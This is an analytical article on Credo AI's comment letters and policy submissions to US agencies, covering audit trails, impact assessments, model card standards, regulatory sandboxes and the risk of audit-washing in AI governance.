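# Credo AI's comment letters and policy submissions under Navrina Singh

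## Credo AI and the government requests it answered

Credo AI sells software for AI governance, meaning the rules, checks and records an organisation uses to control the AI it builds, buys and uses. Navrina Singh, its chief executive, founded the company in 2020. Since 2021 it has sent the US government advice on how to govern AI, mostly in reply to agencies' public requests for comment. The advice focuses on accountability (who answers for an AI system's effects), the documents that should accompany a system, and how to assess it before and after release.

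### The company and its founder

In its September 2021 letter to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Credo AI (2021) introduced itself as a startup whose tools let enterprises "measure, monitor and manage" the risks AI introduces. It said it had worked with over 120 organisations in the previous 18 months to gather insights about governance. These included nonprofits, regulators and academic institutions as well as large companies, so the figure is not a customer count.

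The product has grown since then. The first item on Credo AI's 2026 product menu is a registry where customers list their uses of AI, the models behind them and the outside vendors involved. Workflows then route each entry to the people who must approve it. Another tool searches for "shadow AI", meaning AI that staff use without the organisation's knowledge, and other functions score risks and track compliance. The company also sells Policy Packs, which it describes on its policy page as technical requirements that turn high-level concepts into checklists of steps. By this description, a bank with a new loan-scoring model would register the model, work through the checklist for the applicable law or standard, attach test results and send the file for approval.

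Policy Packs are relevant to Credo AI's advice to government because each framework an agency publishes gives the company something to build into its software for customers to follow. *Credo AI's Comments on NIST's Risk Management Framework GenAI Profile* (Gamboa, 2024), a web summary of one submission, presents the company's suggestions to NIST, then announces that the company has begun to put the profile into its platform and invites readers to get in touch. This commercial interest doesn't make the advice wrong, and a firm that watches enterprises struggle with a framework is well placed to notice where it is unclear. But Credo AI stands to gain from almost any policy under which companies document and assess more, and its proposals all favor such policies.

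Credo AI is still operating. In *The AI Trust Summit 2026*, it invited executives to an event in New York on 22 October 2026, with sessions led by its governance experts and its policy and research teams. The company has also begun to cover AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, by adding an agent standard called AIUC-1 to its platform.

In September 2022 Singh testified on trustworthy AI before the research and technology subcommittee of the US House science committee. By July 2024, according to Credo AI, she sat on the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advises the president and the National AI Initiative Office. She also belonged to an expert group on AI risk and accountability at the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies. The company also lists her as a World Economic Forum "young global leader", which is closer to an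 honour than an advisory post, and as a former executive board member of the Mozilla Foundation and Mozilla AI.

It is less certain which of these roles Singh holds today. A later version of Credo AI's page still lists her as founder and chief executive, and she signed a company post in August 2025. But it also lists her on a committee "which advises President Biden", who left office in January 2025. That line is out of date, so the page is weak evidence for any of her current advisory posts. The roles are also personal, and a report from the advisory committee would be the work of all its members, not a Credo AI submission.

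### How an agency asks, and what a reply can do

A comment process starts with a notice. On 7 May 2024, NIST (2024) published one in the *Federal Register*, the US government's official journal, asking for comments on four draft documents. The deadline was 2 June at 11:59 p.m. Eastern Time, and NIST warned that it might not consider later submissions. A request for information (RFI) usually asks open questions before any draft exists, while a request for comment (RFC) more often seeks criticism of an existing text, though agencies use the labels loosely. The difference affects what a respondent can hope to change. In 2021, NIST had not yet written its framework, so Credo AI could argue about what it should contain, whereas in 2024 the company was proposing amendments to existing drafts.

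Anyone may answer these requests. NIST's published list of comments on one of the four drafts has roughly eighty entries, including ones from Amazon, OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the attorney general of Tennessee with 13 states, and one anonymous person. According to the list, NIST received Credo AI's comment on 2 June. The list also includes a telecoms trade association's comment that arrived on 26 June, which suggests that NIST did not apply the deadline very strictly, at least when posting comments.

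The agency then reads the replies and decides what to do with them, though how much it discloses about that step varies. *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts, 2025) records that NIST revised another of the four drafts on the basis of 57 comments. *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024) describes a much larger docket of over 1,440 comments, about 1,250 of them from individuals writing on their own behalf, and notes that an agency employee read every one. These figures don't show which comments led to which changes. A match between a submission and a final text is therefore only weak evidence of influence. If NIST adds a sentence that Credo AI asked for, dozens of others may have asked for it too, or NIST's staff may already have had it in mind.

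Agencies do not have to follow the comments they receive. OMB's *Request for Information* (2024), a notice about how the government should buy AI, states that responding is voluntary and that comments "may be used to inform sound decision-making". *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, a guide to a 2025 White House request from the advocacy group CAIDP, concedes that an agency may disagree with commenters but holds that they are entitled to a "reasoned response". US administrative law requires agencies to answer significant comments when they make binding regulations. Credo AI's documented comments went to an agency that was writing voluntary guidance and a plan, and it is much less clear that this duty applies there.

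### Three agencies with different powers

NIST, part of the Department of Commerce, writes technical standards and guidance that organisations may adopt or ignore. Its main document on AI is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), first published in full in January 2023. A US–EU roadmap that Goodman quotes describes the AI RMF as voluntary and "not a compliance mechanism". The framework's companion document, the Generative AI Profile (GenAI Profile, numbered AI 600-1), lists risks particular to AI that generates text, images or other content, and actions organisations can take against them.

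The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) is in the same department but has a different role, as the president's "principal advisor on telecommunications and information policy issues", an official description quoted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023). In April 2023, NTIA asked the public in its *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023) which measures, self-regulatory or regulatory, would make AI systems accountable. The inquiry led to a set of recommendations, most of them for other parts of the government to carry out.

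The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the Executive Office of the President, can go beyond voluntary guidance and set requirements for federal agencies. In November 2023 OMB (2023) sought comment on a draft memorandum that would do this for AI, including minimum risk practices wherever agencies' use of it affects the public's rights or safety. Such a memorandum doesn't directly bind private companies, but if they want to sell to the government, the agency's obligations tend to appear in the contract. A buyer can also make voluntary guidance such as the AI RMF a condition of purchase, so for a seller of compliance software the distinction between guidance and rules is less sharp than it looks.

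Several agencies asked overlapping questions within a couple of years, and some respondents complained. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in its response to NTIA, objected to the scope of the questions and to the number of government bodies requesting comment on AI at once.

### The terms Credo AI uses

A few terms that recur in the company's submissions are easy to confuse. An audit trail is a record of the decisions, data and tests behind an AI system, from the first idea to its use. An audit is a check of a system or an organisation against stated criteria, often by an outside party, and is difficult to do without an audit trail. An impact assessment is a structured study of whom a system may affect, how, and what its owner will do about it. Model cards and data cards are standard documents, much shorter than an impact assessment, that describe a model or a dataset, its intended uses and its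 limits.

Documents such as model cards and impact assessments move along what Credo AI calls the AI value chain, the organisations that supply data, build models, adapt them and put them to use. Suppose one company trains a language model, a second turns it into a tool for sorting job applications, and an employer buys the tool. The second company depends on the first for a model card because it did not train the model and cannot reconstruct how that was done. The employer knows things that neither supplier does, such as who is applying and what happens to the people the tool ranks last, so an impact assessment written by the first company alone would leave these out.

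### What Credo AI filed, and who put their name to it

Three submissions to federal agencies are well documented, and all three went to NIST.

| Date | Recipient | What NIST asked | Names attached | Form of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 September 2021 | NIST | What a planned AI risk management framework should cover. Credo AI answered on three topics: the greatest challenges in managing AI risk, existing standards and frameworks, and how far the framework should deal with governance | Signed by Navrina Singh, Ian Eisenberg, Susannah Shattuck and Alan Davidson | Full text |
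| 2 June 2024 (received) | NIST | Comments on the draft GenAI Profile, AI 600-1 | Web summary by Lucía Gamboa | Credo AI's summary of 4 June 2024, with a link to the submission |
| 2 June 2024 (received) | NIST | Comments on a draft plan for US engagement in global AI standards, AI 100-5 | Web summary by Lucía Gamboa | Credo AI's summary of 10 June 2024, with a link to the submission |

The 2021 letter is the only one of the three that Singh signed. The other signatories were Eisenberg, then a senior data scientist at the company; Shattuck, its head of product; and Davidson, an adviser on technology policy. It is unclear who drafted which parts. Three weeks later, the company posted the text on its own site as *Credo AI Comments on NIST's Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Davidson, 2021), with only Davidson in the byline but all four names at the foot. Much of the letter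 reports what the company had seen in the field, so the product and data science staff may well have supplied a good part of it.

NIST logged Credo AI's comments on the GenAI Profile and the standards plan on 2 June 2024, and the later dates are those of the company's web posts about them. Lucía Gamboa, who wrote about policy for Credo AI, has the byline on both posts, and Singh's name is on neither. The second post, *Credo AI's Comments on NIST's Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (Gamboa, 2024), sets out the company's priorities for standards work in some detail. The post on the GenAI Profile is much less detailed and introduces its three groups of proposals as "some of our suggestions". Both posts are summaries the company wrote for its own readers, including customers, so they are good evidence of what Credo AI wanted to be known for recommending but weaker evidence of the exact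 wording it submitted to NIST.

Some other documents resemble comment letters but are not. *Written Statement of Navrina Singh* (Singh, 2023), dated 29 November 2023, is the most substantial. Singh prepared it for the Senate AI Insight Forum, a series of meetings that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, convened to work towards AI legislation. Participants came by invitation, had no draft to mark up, and addressed legislators who could write binding law if they agreed. Singh proposed mandatory disclosures by companies and a federal body with authority to regulate AI, which was more ambitious than the contents Credo AI proposed to NIST for a voluntary framework. The setting probably explains some of that difference. She wrote in the first person and hers is the only name on the statement, though she says "we" whenever she gives the company's position.

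Credo AI also gave a presentation to a Connecticut state task force in September 2023, outside any federal request for comment. It is less clear whether the company made a submission on the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan. In *America's AI Action Plan*, Singh and Ray (2025) welcomed the finished plan and said they could see "our recommendations" reflected in it. They did not identify a filing in which Credo AI had made those recommendations, so the post does not establish a fourth submission.

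## Accountability and audit trails in the 2021 letter to NIST

Credo AI's letter answered a request NIST published in July 2021. It is dated 15 September, the final deadline NIST set in a follow-up notice, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2021). Credo AI accepted that technical problems such as robustness and fairness were hard, but thought the most pressing problems lay in the processes and incentives around AI development. Most of its requests to NIST follow from that judgement.

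### Four problems, with translation first

Compliance officers, auditors and policy staff have views on how to deploy AI safely, but they struggle to express them in a form that engineers can act on, and the engineers' metrics mean little to them. For instance, a compliance officer may know that a hiring tool must not discriminate, while the engineer needs to know which measure of fairness to compute and what score counts as a pass. Credo AI thought such groups differed in values as well as vocabulary. It called translation between them "the single most important challenge facing AI right now", because the other problems need several kinds of expertise, which nobody can combine without translation.

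Policy also moves more slowly than the technology. In Credo AI's view, a general rule may apply for years but change little about how companies build AI, while a specific one can go out of date quickly or, if strictly enforced, stifle innovation. The company expected rules to change along with AI and thought only experience would show which ones work.

The third problem Credo AI raised was that regulators can't learn much from experience if they can't tell which systems are risky. Its answer was the audit trail. The fourth problem was incentives, since a developer may gain more by racing for performance than by taking care, and may want to keep secret what an outsider would need to see.

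Credo AI held that the first three problems "subsume" the incentive problem. This is the least convincing step in its argument, because engineers and lawyers who understand each other perfectly may still agree to release a model early if a competitor is about to. The company partly concedes this when it looks to governments and certification bodies to set constraints on developers. It also offered no data for putting translation, the service it sells, first, and based the ranking on what it had heard from organisations in the field.

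### The five human factors

By 2021 many software tools for managing machine learning advertised "governance" features. Credo AI objected that these mostly helped engineers find technical faults, such as biased outputs or incoming data that no longer resembled the training data, and didn't cover the choices people make along the way. The company asked NIST to include five kinds of choice in its framework.

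The earliest decision is the use case, meaning where and when to apply machine learning at all. Credo AI wanted the use case to play a major role in how an organisation governs the system, and noted that business concerns and the creators' own preferences shape it as much as technical concerns do. The next decisions are about data. People choose which records to train on, and may pick a sample that misrepresents the population (selection bias). They also attach the labels that a model learns from, and their judgements can be skewed (labelling bias).

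The third item is evaluation criteria. Customers had told Credo AI that deciding what counts as a good model was a very manual process, in which business, compliance and technical staff must agree on how much performance, robustness and fairness a use requires and which metrics to measure them with. The company added that office politics affects the result, which is useful for a standards agency to know because test scores don't show it.

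The fourth factor is team diversity, which Credo AI wanted organisations to consider when they estimate the risk of harmful bias. The last is approval and individual accountability. Credo AI argued that people who answer for the outcomes of their decisions have a reason to make good ones, so the framework should set a standard for holding both individuals and organisations accountable.

### What an audit trail would hold

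Credo AI wanted every system to have an audit trail. It said that existing accounts of risk tended to neglect who was on the team, where the data came from, and what evaluation standards the developer had committed to beforehand. With enough of these records, the company argued, people could begin to see which components of a system are associated with poor outcomes. This would require someone to compare records across many systems. Credo AI did not specify who would hold the records, for how long, or in what format.

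An invented example shows what one trail could do. Suppose a logistics company builds a model to screen CVs for supervisor jobs.

| Decision | Who decides | What the trail records |
|---|---|---|
| Use case | Head of recruitment, with a company lawyer | The model will rank applicants, and recruiters will read only the top fifth. The lawyer preferred a simple check for required licences |
| Data | Data scientist | 9,000 past hires from 2012 to 2019. A "good" hire is someone with two years of unbroken service |
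| Evaluation criteria | Managers from recruitment, compliance and engineering | 3 March: women must reach the top fifth at no less than 80% of the men's rate |
| Team | Engineering manager | Four engineers, all men, none with experience of recruitment |
| Approval | Vice-president for operations | 9 June: signature, with test results attached |

In a test on 20 May, 22% of the men reach the top fifth but only 16.5% of the women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is too low to pass. On 2 June the head of recruitment lowers the minimum ratio to 70%, and the vice-president signs a week later. A year after launch, several women who took parental leave in earlier jobs complain that they never get an interview.

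Without the audit trail, an investigator could still give the model pairs of CVs that differ only in a career break and measure the gap in scores. The trail adds a likely cause, since the definition of a good hire counted leave against people. It also shows that the company knew about the shortfall before launch and moved the threshold, and it records who moved it and who signed. Fixing the standard in advance makes that change visible. If the file held only the final floor of 70%, the model would appear to have passed.

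Even so, the investigator would only suspect the cause. To confirm it, someone would have to retrain the model with a different definition of a good hire and see whether the gap closes.

### Where the record stops helping

A system can be harmful even if its record is complete. If the invented model had reached 82% in May, its file would be complete, but the model might still reject applicants with disabilities, a group nobody had thought to test it on. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report Credo AI linked, makes a similar distinction. It treats verifiable claims, which are statements by developers that other parties can check, as one part of trustworthy development, along with relevant laws and their enforcement.

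The audit trail is also in some tension with individual accountability. Employees who know an entry may later show they were at fault have a reason to write guardedly or to settle awkward points by phone. Credo AI didn't discuss this, although both proposals depend on honest entries.

Credo AI acknowledged that developers' protection of their intellectual property can limit others' ability to verify claims about an AI system. This is a significant concession, because Credo AI regarded such verification as necessary for any other kind of oversight. An audit trail that stays inside the company may help its managers, but the rejected applicants and their lawyers would have to trust the company about what it contains. One partial remedy is to let an outside auditor read the trail under a duty of confidentiality. Credo AI recommended external audits in its conclusion, but did not connect them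 to this problem or discuss what access the auditor would need.

### Does a diverse team build a less biased model?

Credo AI told NIST that "studies have shown" that a team's diversity is one of the most important factors in its ability to confront harmful bias, but the only study it linked doesn't support the claim.

In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) had about 400 machine-learning engineers each write an algorithm to predict people's performance in mathematics from biographical details on a job application, then apply it to 20,000 new people. Most of the engineers were attending a university bootcamp, and 60 were freelancers. The researchers knew the true test scores, so they could measure the errors in about 8.2 million predictions. They also tested the algorithms on pairs of candidates who differed only in gender.

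They randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. One received training data with realistic sampling flaws, and another received data without those flaws. The other two received the flawed data and a plain reminder that algorithms can be biased, and one of these also received a short, jargon-free paper on correcting the sample.

Biased predictions came mostly from biased data. About a third of the benefit of better data came from engineers who had it working harder and responding more to incentives. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic, but did little to reduce bias. Engineers who understood the technical paper did reduce bias, but most didn't follow its advice and ended up with worse algorithms than the group that had only the reminder.

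Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women or minority engineers wrote less biased code, but they did find that engineers from the same demographic group, particularly those of the same gender, tended to make similar errors. If two men overestimate the same candidates, averaging their predictions doesn't remove the error, whereas a man's and a woman's errors are more likely to cancel out. Mixed teams therefore have an advantage in accuracy, which supports diversity for a different reason than the one Credo AI gave.

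The experiment doesn't refute Credo AI either. Only about 5% of the engineers were Black or Latino, perhaps 20 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in that group. More importantly, each engineer worked alone, and the "teams" were averages that the researchers calculated afterwards. Nobody could object to a colleague's plan or point out that a definition of a good hire would penalise mothers. Credo AI also claimed that teams which don't represent affected communities find it harder to foresee harms to those communities, and an experiment with a fixed task can't test that. The study best supports another of the company's five factors, the decisions about data.

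VentureBeat read the study similarly to Credo AI, but made a stronger claim in its headline, *Columbia researchers find white men are the worst at reducing AI bias*.

### Could private regulators adapt faster?

Credo AI claimed that third-party governance organisations could work out which policies succeed and adapt them over time. In support, it linked to *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), by Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto. Clark and Hadfield argue that companies invest heavily in AI and the engineers to build it, while the public bodies that design rules for it have limited budgets and attract few technical staff. The paper suggests creating a market in regulation to attract some of that talent to regulatory work.

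Governments would set the required outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. They would then license several private regulators and require every firm in the field to buy oversight from one of them. Each regulator would choose its own methods. It might demand data from the cars and use machine learning to spot driving that makes a crash more likely. Firms could switch to a cheaper or more efficient regulator, which would keep up the pressure to innovate. The government would test whether each regulator achieved those outcomes, and suspend or revoke the licences of those that failed.

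The main objection is that a private regulator's customers are the firms it regulates, so it may win business by being lenient. Clark and Hadfield raise this themselves and cite credit rating agencies as a warning. Investors once paid for ratings, but in the 1970s the agencies began charging bond issuers instead. Financial rules came to depend on these ratings, while the government did little to oversee the agencies. In 2008, whole classes of securities fell from AAA to junk almost overnight. Clark and Hadfield reply that a government can supervise five or ten private regulators more easily than a thousand companies, provided it has the budget and is willing to withdraw a licence. They also admit that the market may not work where only two or three companies build a given kind of AI.

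Clark and Hadfield's most encouraging precedent is a scheme in which five countries accept a single private audit of a medical device maker. Participation rose from 222 manufacturers in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018, though Clark and Hadfield thought it was too early to judge how well the scheme worked. Governments still set the standards in this scheme, so it doesn't test whether private bodies can adapt rules faster. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which develops the proposal further, adds that private regulators would draw on knowledge from everyday practice that governments lack. This is close to Credo AI's point about breadth of perspective, but it is an argument rather than an empirical finding.

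Credo AI's version suggested only that government bodies "could interact fruitfully" with third parties to steer policy, and also left out the original's licences and the threat to revoke them. Without revocable licences, a governance firm that depends on fees from the companies it oversees would be in much the same position as the rating agencies.

### What NIST published, and what has happened to it

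NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of the finished framework, divides risk management into four functions. Govern covers an organisation's policies, roles and culture, Map establishes what a system is for and whom it may affect, Measure tests the system, and Manage addresses the risks found. Credo AI's requests on accountability and diversity correspond most closely to Govern, and the other three human factors mostly belong to Map and Measure.

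| Credo AI's request | Closest provisions | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Use case decisions | Map 1.1: understand and document purposes, users and settings | Little; Map should also inform a decision on whether to go ahead |
| Data decisions | Map 2.3: document how the organisation collects and selects data | Asks whether data are representative and suitable, less about who chose them |
| Evaluation criteria | Measure 2.1: document test sets and metrics | No call to fix the pass mark before the test |
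| Team diversity | Govern 3.1: a diverse team informs decisions about risk | Counts disciplines and experience as well as demographics |
| Approval and individual accountability | Govern 2.1 and 2.3: document roles; executives take responsibility for decisions about risk | Responsibility sits with executives more than with whoever made each choice |
| Audit trail | Govern 4.2: teams document risks and potential impacts | Narrower than a full history of the system |

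The companion playbook comes closer to the audit trail. NIST's *Govern* suggests that organisations document the business justification for a system, the alternatives they considered, the training data, the test results and the contact details of those involved, and store all this so that staff can retrieve it quickly after an incident. In the invented CV case, these records would include the lawyer's preference for a licence check but might not include the first pass mark. Credo AI had asked for "requirements", but the playbook is as voluntary as the framework, so an organisation can skip any of these suggestions.

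This overlap does not show that the letter influenced NIST. The agency had already asked in its request whether the framework should cover the makeup of development teams. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) also credits three workshops and public comments on a concept paper and two drafts. In the same question about development teams, NIST mentioned grievance and redress, which Credo AI did not address in its answer. NIST's playbook suggests giving affected people a way to contest a system's outcomes, which the rejected applicants in the example would probably value more than well-kept records.

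The framework's diversity provisions may be removed. In July 2025, the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* told NIST to remove references to "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion", misinformation and climate change from the framework, in a section on free speech and American values. In August 2026, NIST's site still carried the 2023 text and described a revised version as in progress. NIST has meanwhile continued to build on the 2023 text. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* page announces an April 2026 concept note for a companion profile on critical infrastructure.

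The framework has also kept its name so far. Dickey reports in *AI by any other name?* that an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". NIST updated its topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), the next day, but the page still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework".

Govern 3 is the most vulnerable provision because its heading refers to "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility". Map 1.2 is also vulnerable because it calls for demographic diversity among the people who establish a system's context. But NIST could delete the demographic wording and keep both provisions' calls for a mix of disciplines or expertise. Those calls are relevant to the problem Credo AI had ranked first, translation between specialists.

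## Disclosure, impact assessments and audits in 2023 and 2024

NIST's framework is voluntary, so a company can say it follows it without anyone having to verify the claim. NTIA's April 2023 request for comment contained 34 questions on audits, assessments, certifications and other ways for companies to earn trust in their AI. Credo AI replied, bringing its known federal submissions to four. Singh raised many of the same ideas with senators in November 2023, and the company returned to some of them in its two submissions to NIST in June 2024.

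### From disclosure to consequences

In the NTIA report that followed in March 2024, Goodman describes accountability as a chain in which companies disclose information about an AI system, evaluators use it to test the system, and courts, regulators or customers act on the findings. This process achieves little if nobody can use the disclosed information or if the company can ignore the findings.

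In one of her examples, an employer relies on an AI system for hiring and needs to know whether the people in the system's training data resemble the employer's applicants. If the developer describes the data and an evaluator finds that the system wrongly ranks older applicants last, a regulator could intervene or a rejected applicant could sue. Without that disclosure and evaluation, the applicant might never learn that AI was involved.

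Auditors can check whether a system does what its maker claims. The answer is often yes or no, and consumer protection law already penalises false claims, but a company that claims very little will pass easily. Auditors can instead apply their own criteria, such as a limit on unequal error rates. People must first agree on those criteria, and Goodman found a shortage of agreed standards for evaluating AI.

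She nevertheless recommended that federal agencies use existing or new powers to require independent evaluations of high-risk systems where needed. She conceded that this might not yet be feasible for every high-risk system because AI auditing was an immature field, but she expected requirements to speed its growth. In the passages she quotes, Credo AI doesn't ask for mandatory independent audits.

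### Credo AI's comment to NTIA

Goodman cites Credo AI's comment in seven notes, which refer to pages as high as nine. She chose passages that supported her own points, so they show what NTIA found useful and may leave out what Credo AI considered most important. One passage concerns foundation models, general-purpose models that other companies can adapt to many tasks.

| Credo AI's recommendation | What NTIA did with it |
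|---|---|
| A taxonomy of AI risks, to show companies what to consider when they assess a system's impact | Noted the interest in such guidance and pointed to NIST's work on profiles for particular fields |
| Dedicated federal oversight, possibly by a new independent agency or a Cabinet-level post | Recommended more capacity to deal with risks across sectors, in existing agencies or new bodies |
| Special disclosures to government about foundation models and how companies manage their safety | Favoured obligations that increase with a system's risks and capabilities |
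| Some disclosures for regulators and downstream developers only | Accepted that some information might be confidential, but wanted some to reach the public |
| An "assurance sandbox" where companies could try out requirements | Called for thorough study of sandboxes, but left them out of its eight recommendations |

Other commenters made many of the same requests. For example, Goodman lists seven who also asked for sandboxes, including a Stanford researcher and the American Legislative Exchange Council.

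Credo AI wanted to keep some disclosures from the general public so that they would be "fit for purpose". There is a reasonable case for this, since a developer building on a model needs technical detail that would mean little to most consumers, and a regulator may need safety information that could help an attacker. But the restriction would also prevent journalists and independent researchers from checking what a company had told the regulator.

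### What Singh asked of the Senate

In her November 2023 statement to legislators, Singh proposed that Congress require companies to report on responsible AI. The reports would include the percentage of investment going to AI safety and governance, evaluations of the risks and impacts of the company's AI systems, and the steps the company takes to govern them before and after deployment.

The investment figure is probably the least useful part. A developer that spends $1 billion on AI and 2% of it on safety puts $20 million into safety, while a start-up that spends 20% of $1 million puts in $200,000. The start-up would look ten times as committed despite spending a hundredth as much, and neither percentage shows whether the system is safe. Singh did not define what would count as safety work, so a company could also improve its figure by relabelling ordinary testing.

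Outsiders would learn more from the evaluations. Singh described an impact assessment before deployment as a "litmus test" that would measure a system's performance, robustness and fairness, explain how it works and set out its intended and unintended risks. She compared it to environmental, privacy and human rights assessments. But in a comment that Goodman quotes, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, reminded NTIA that environmental assessments usually require public participation. Singh wanted assessors to consult the organisation building a system about which performance metrics were "acceptable", but gave no comparable role to the people the system affects.

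The choice of metric can decide whether a system passes an evaluation. Singh told senators that there is no single definition of fairness and that evaluations should depend on the use, and a lending example supports her. Suppose 60 of 100 loan applicants in one group would repay, and 40 of 100 in another. A lender that predicts this perfectly approves 60 and 40, so it is fair if the measure is equal error rates but not if it is equal approval rates. To approve 50 from each group, it would have to reject ten people in the first who would repay and accept ten in the second who would default.

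A standard for lending could specify which measure applies. If lenders choose the measure themselves, they can pick one their model already passes. Use-specific evaluation therefore needs someone other than the developer to make the final decision, and Singh's statement is vague about who that would be.

Her sandboxes would give companies a "grace period" to test ways of explaining their systems and reducing risks. Regulators would give feedback, and early mistakes would not lead to fines. Credo AI had described much the same arrangement in its comment to NTIA, with "limited indemnity to start" and non-financial consequences for violations. The idea makes most sense where nobody yet knows what a good explanation of a model's output looks like. A company that risks a fine for its first attempt may disclose as little as it can.

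Singh didn't say how long the grace period would last or, more important to the public, whether someone harmed by a system in the sandbox could still sue. Senator Dick Durbin, in his own comment to NTIA, opposed any attempt to exempt AI developers or users from liability for the harm AI causes. Goodman described sandboxes as controlled and limited in time, and wanted affected communities to have a say before the government adopted them.

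The statement is also in some tension with the company's comment to NTIA. Singh called the disclosures public and wanted buyers to use them, with industry benchmarks, to compare vendors. She may have meant different documents from those Credo AI wanted to restrict. BSA, a software trade association, warned NTIA that companies would examine themselves less thoroughly if they had to publish their internal assessments, a risk Singh did not discuss. A company could publish a summary and give the full assessment to a regulator, which would fit both of Credo AI's positions. Goodman likewise suggests several versions of a disclosure, with different levels of detail for different readers.

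### Turning the GenAI Profile into tasks

According to Gamboa's summary of the GenAI Profile submission, Credo AI wanted NIST to divide the draft's risks into model risks and output risks, to match how companies develop products.

The summary doesn't define model risks and output risks, but the first probably includes a model memorising personal details from its training data, and the second a chatbot giving a customer a false answer. The developer can remove personal details before training, whereas a company that buys the finished model can usually only check or filter its outputs. Sorting risks this way would help each company identify the ones it can reduce.

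Some risks would belong in both categories. When a chatbot reveals someone's home address, a filter can block the answer, but the address remains in the model and a differently worded question may get it out. A company that looked only at the output list might wrongly consider the problem solved.

Credo AI also proposed changes to the actions that the profile recommends for addressing these risks. NIST would link each action to a risk, and each risk to specific scenarios. It would mark whether an action concerns the whole organisation or a single system. Users could filter the list by their model's characteristics, so that a company with a text-only model could skip the actions on images. NIST would also break large actions into smaller steps and define the evidence for each.

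One broad item in NTIA's report is Goodman's suggestion that auditors ask whether a company has adequate controls "to ensure periodic monitoring and review of the system's operation". To show how this would work, the example below rewrites that item in Credo AI's form for an insurer's chatbot, using invented steps and figures. The risk is an output risk, and the scenario is that the chatbot tells a customer her policy covers flood damage when it does not.

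| Step | Level | Who does it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide how often to review chatbots and who will do it | Organisation | Head of compliance | Signed policy |
| Each month, check 300 randomly chosen answers against the policy documents | System | Customer service manager | The answers, with a verdict on each |
| Correct the faults and ask the failed questions again | System | Engineer | Results before and after |
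| Each quarter, decide whether to keep the chatbot running | System | Risk committee | Minutes that record the decision and reasons |

Under the original item, a company has to work out what "periodic" means and who is responsible for the review. In the new form, four people know what they have to do, and a manager can see which step is late. The format also suits governance software such as Credo AI's, which can assign each step and store the evidence.

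Staff may mistake the list for the whole job. The US–EU roadmap that Goodman quotes warns that NIST's framework is not "a checklist intended to be used in isolation". The insurer's staff could complete all four steps without asking whether a chatbot should answer questions about flood cover at all. That decision about the use case was the first human factor in Credo AI's 2021 letter, and it is hard to break into small steps.

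### Shared terms, standard cards and audits

Credo AI's other June 2024 submission concerned NIST's plan for US work on global AI standards. Gamboa reports that the company wanted clearer definitions of "algorithmic discrimination", "risk assessment" and "AI impact assessment". NTIA's documents show why such definitions are useful. In its 2023 request, the agency accepted that a company could audit its own system. In the 2024 report, Goodman uses "audit" only for independent evaluations. A company that had examined itself could truthfully claim an audit under the first definition but not the second.

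The company also asked for a standard way to disclose model cards and data cards, so that developers who adapt a model have the information they need to test it for a particular use. Existing cards varied widely. Goodman found that Meta's card for its first LLaMA model listed the sources of the training data by share, including 67% from a collection called CCNet and 4.5% from the code-sharing site GitHub. For Llama 2, Meta disclosed only that it had used a new mix of publicly available data, none of it from Meta's own products or services. In its technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI declined to explain how it had put its dataset together.

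A standard card with a space for data sources would make such omissions easier to spot. It might not fix them, because a developer could simply write "publicly available data". The standard would have to specify how much detail is enough, and someone would have to require companies to use it. Gamboa's summary proposes a common format but does not identify who would require it.

Next, Credo AI proposed a standard for auditing how organisations manage AI risk, so that auditors would work consistently. Goodman thought auditors should also assess whether a system works as claimed and whether its remaining risks are acceptable. A company can have an orderly process for managing risk and still fail on both counts. The proposal also overlapped with standards that, Goodman notes, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) was already developing for AI management systems and the bodies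 that audit them.

An audit standard would also have to address auditors' independence, which affects Credo AI directly. Goodman names the company among auditors that were already using their own methods to measure AI systems, although its main business is governance software. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires audits of the largest online platforms, and an auditor's independence under the act depends partly on what other services it sold the platform in the previous 12 months. If the United States adopted a similar rule for AI, a firm would probably have trouble auditing a customer to which it had supplied governance software.

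For companies that sell abroad, Gamboa suggests mutual recognition agreements, under which each government accepts tests or certificates from approved bodies in the other country. The two countries can keep different rules, since a US body could test a product against European requirements and save the company a second assessment overseas. But each government has to trust the other's auditors, which is a good reason to agree on an audit standard first.

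Credo AI wanted standards that organisations of all sizes could act on, and recommended workshops to teach smaller businesses about them. Cost may be a larger obstacle for those businesses than lack of knowledge. Goodman calculated that it would cost more than $1,700 just to read the ISO and engineering standards that commenters had cited. A trade body estimated that an audit would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, though other commenters thought costs would vary widely or be modest compared with the cost of development.

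### Can standard forms make AI safer?

A company could adopt nearly all of these formats and still release a dangerous system. The insurer's file would be equally complete whether the monthly check found 6 wrong answers out of 300 or 60, because none of the four steps sets a limit on errors. Goodman identifies the same weakness in technical standards. They often specify how to measure a risk without setting an acceptable level, and complying with such a standard doesn't show that the risk is under control.

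A weak audit may mislead people. In an earlier article with Julia Trehu, Goodman coined the term "audit-washing" for the use of weak audit criteria to misrepresent a system's performance or risks. A buyer who sees a certificate may ask fewer questions than one who sees none. Collecting signatures on forms can also take a small team a week that it could have spent on testing.

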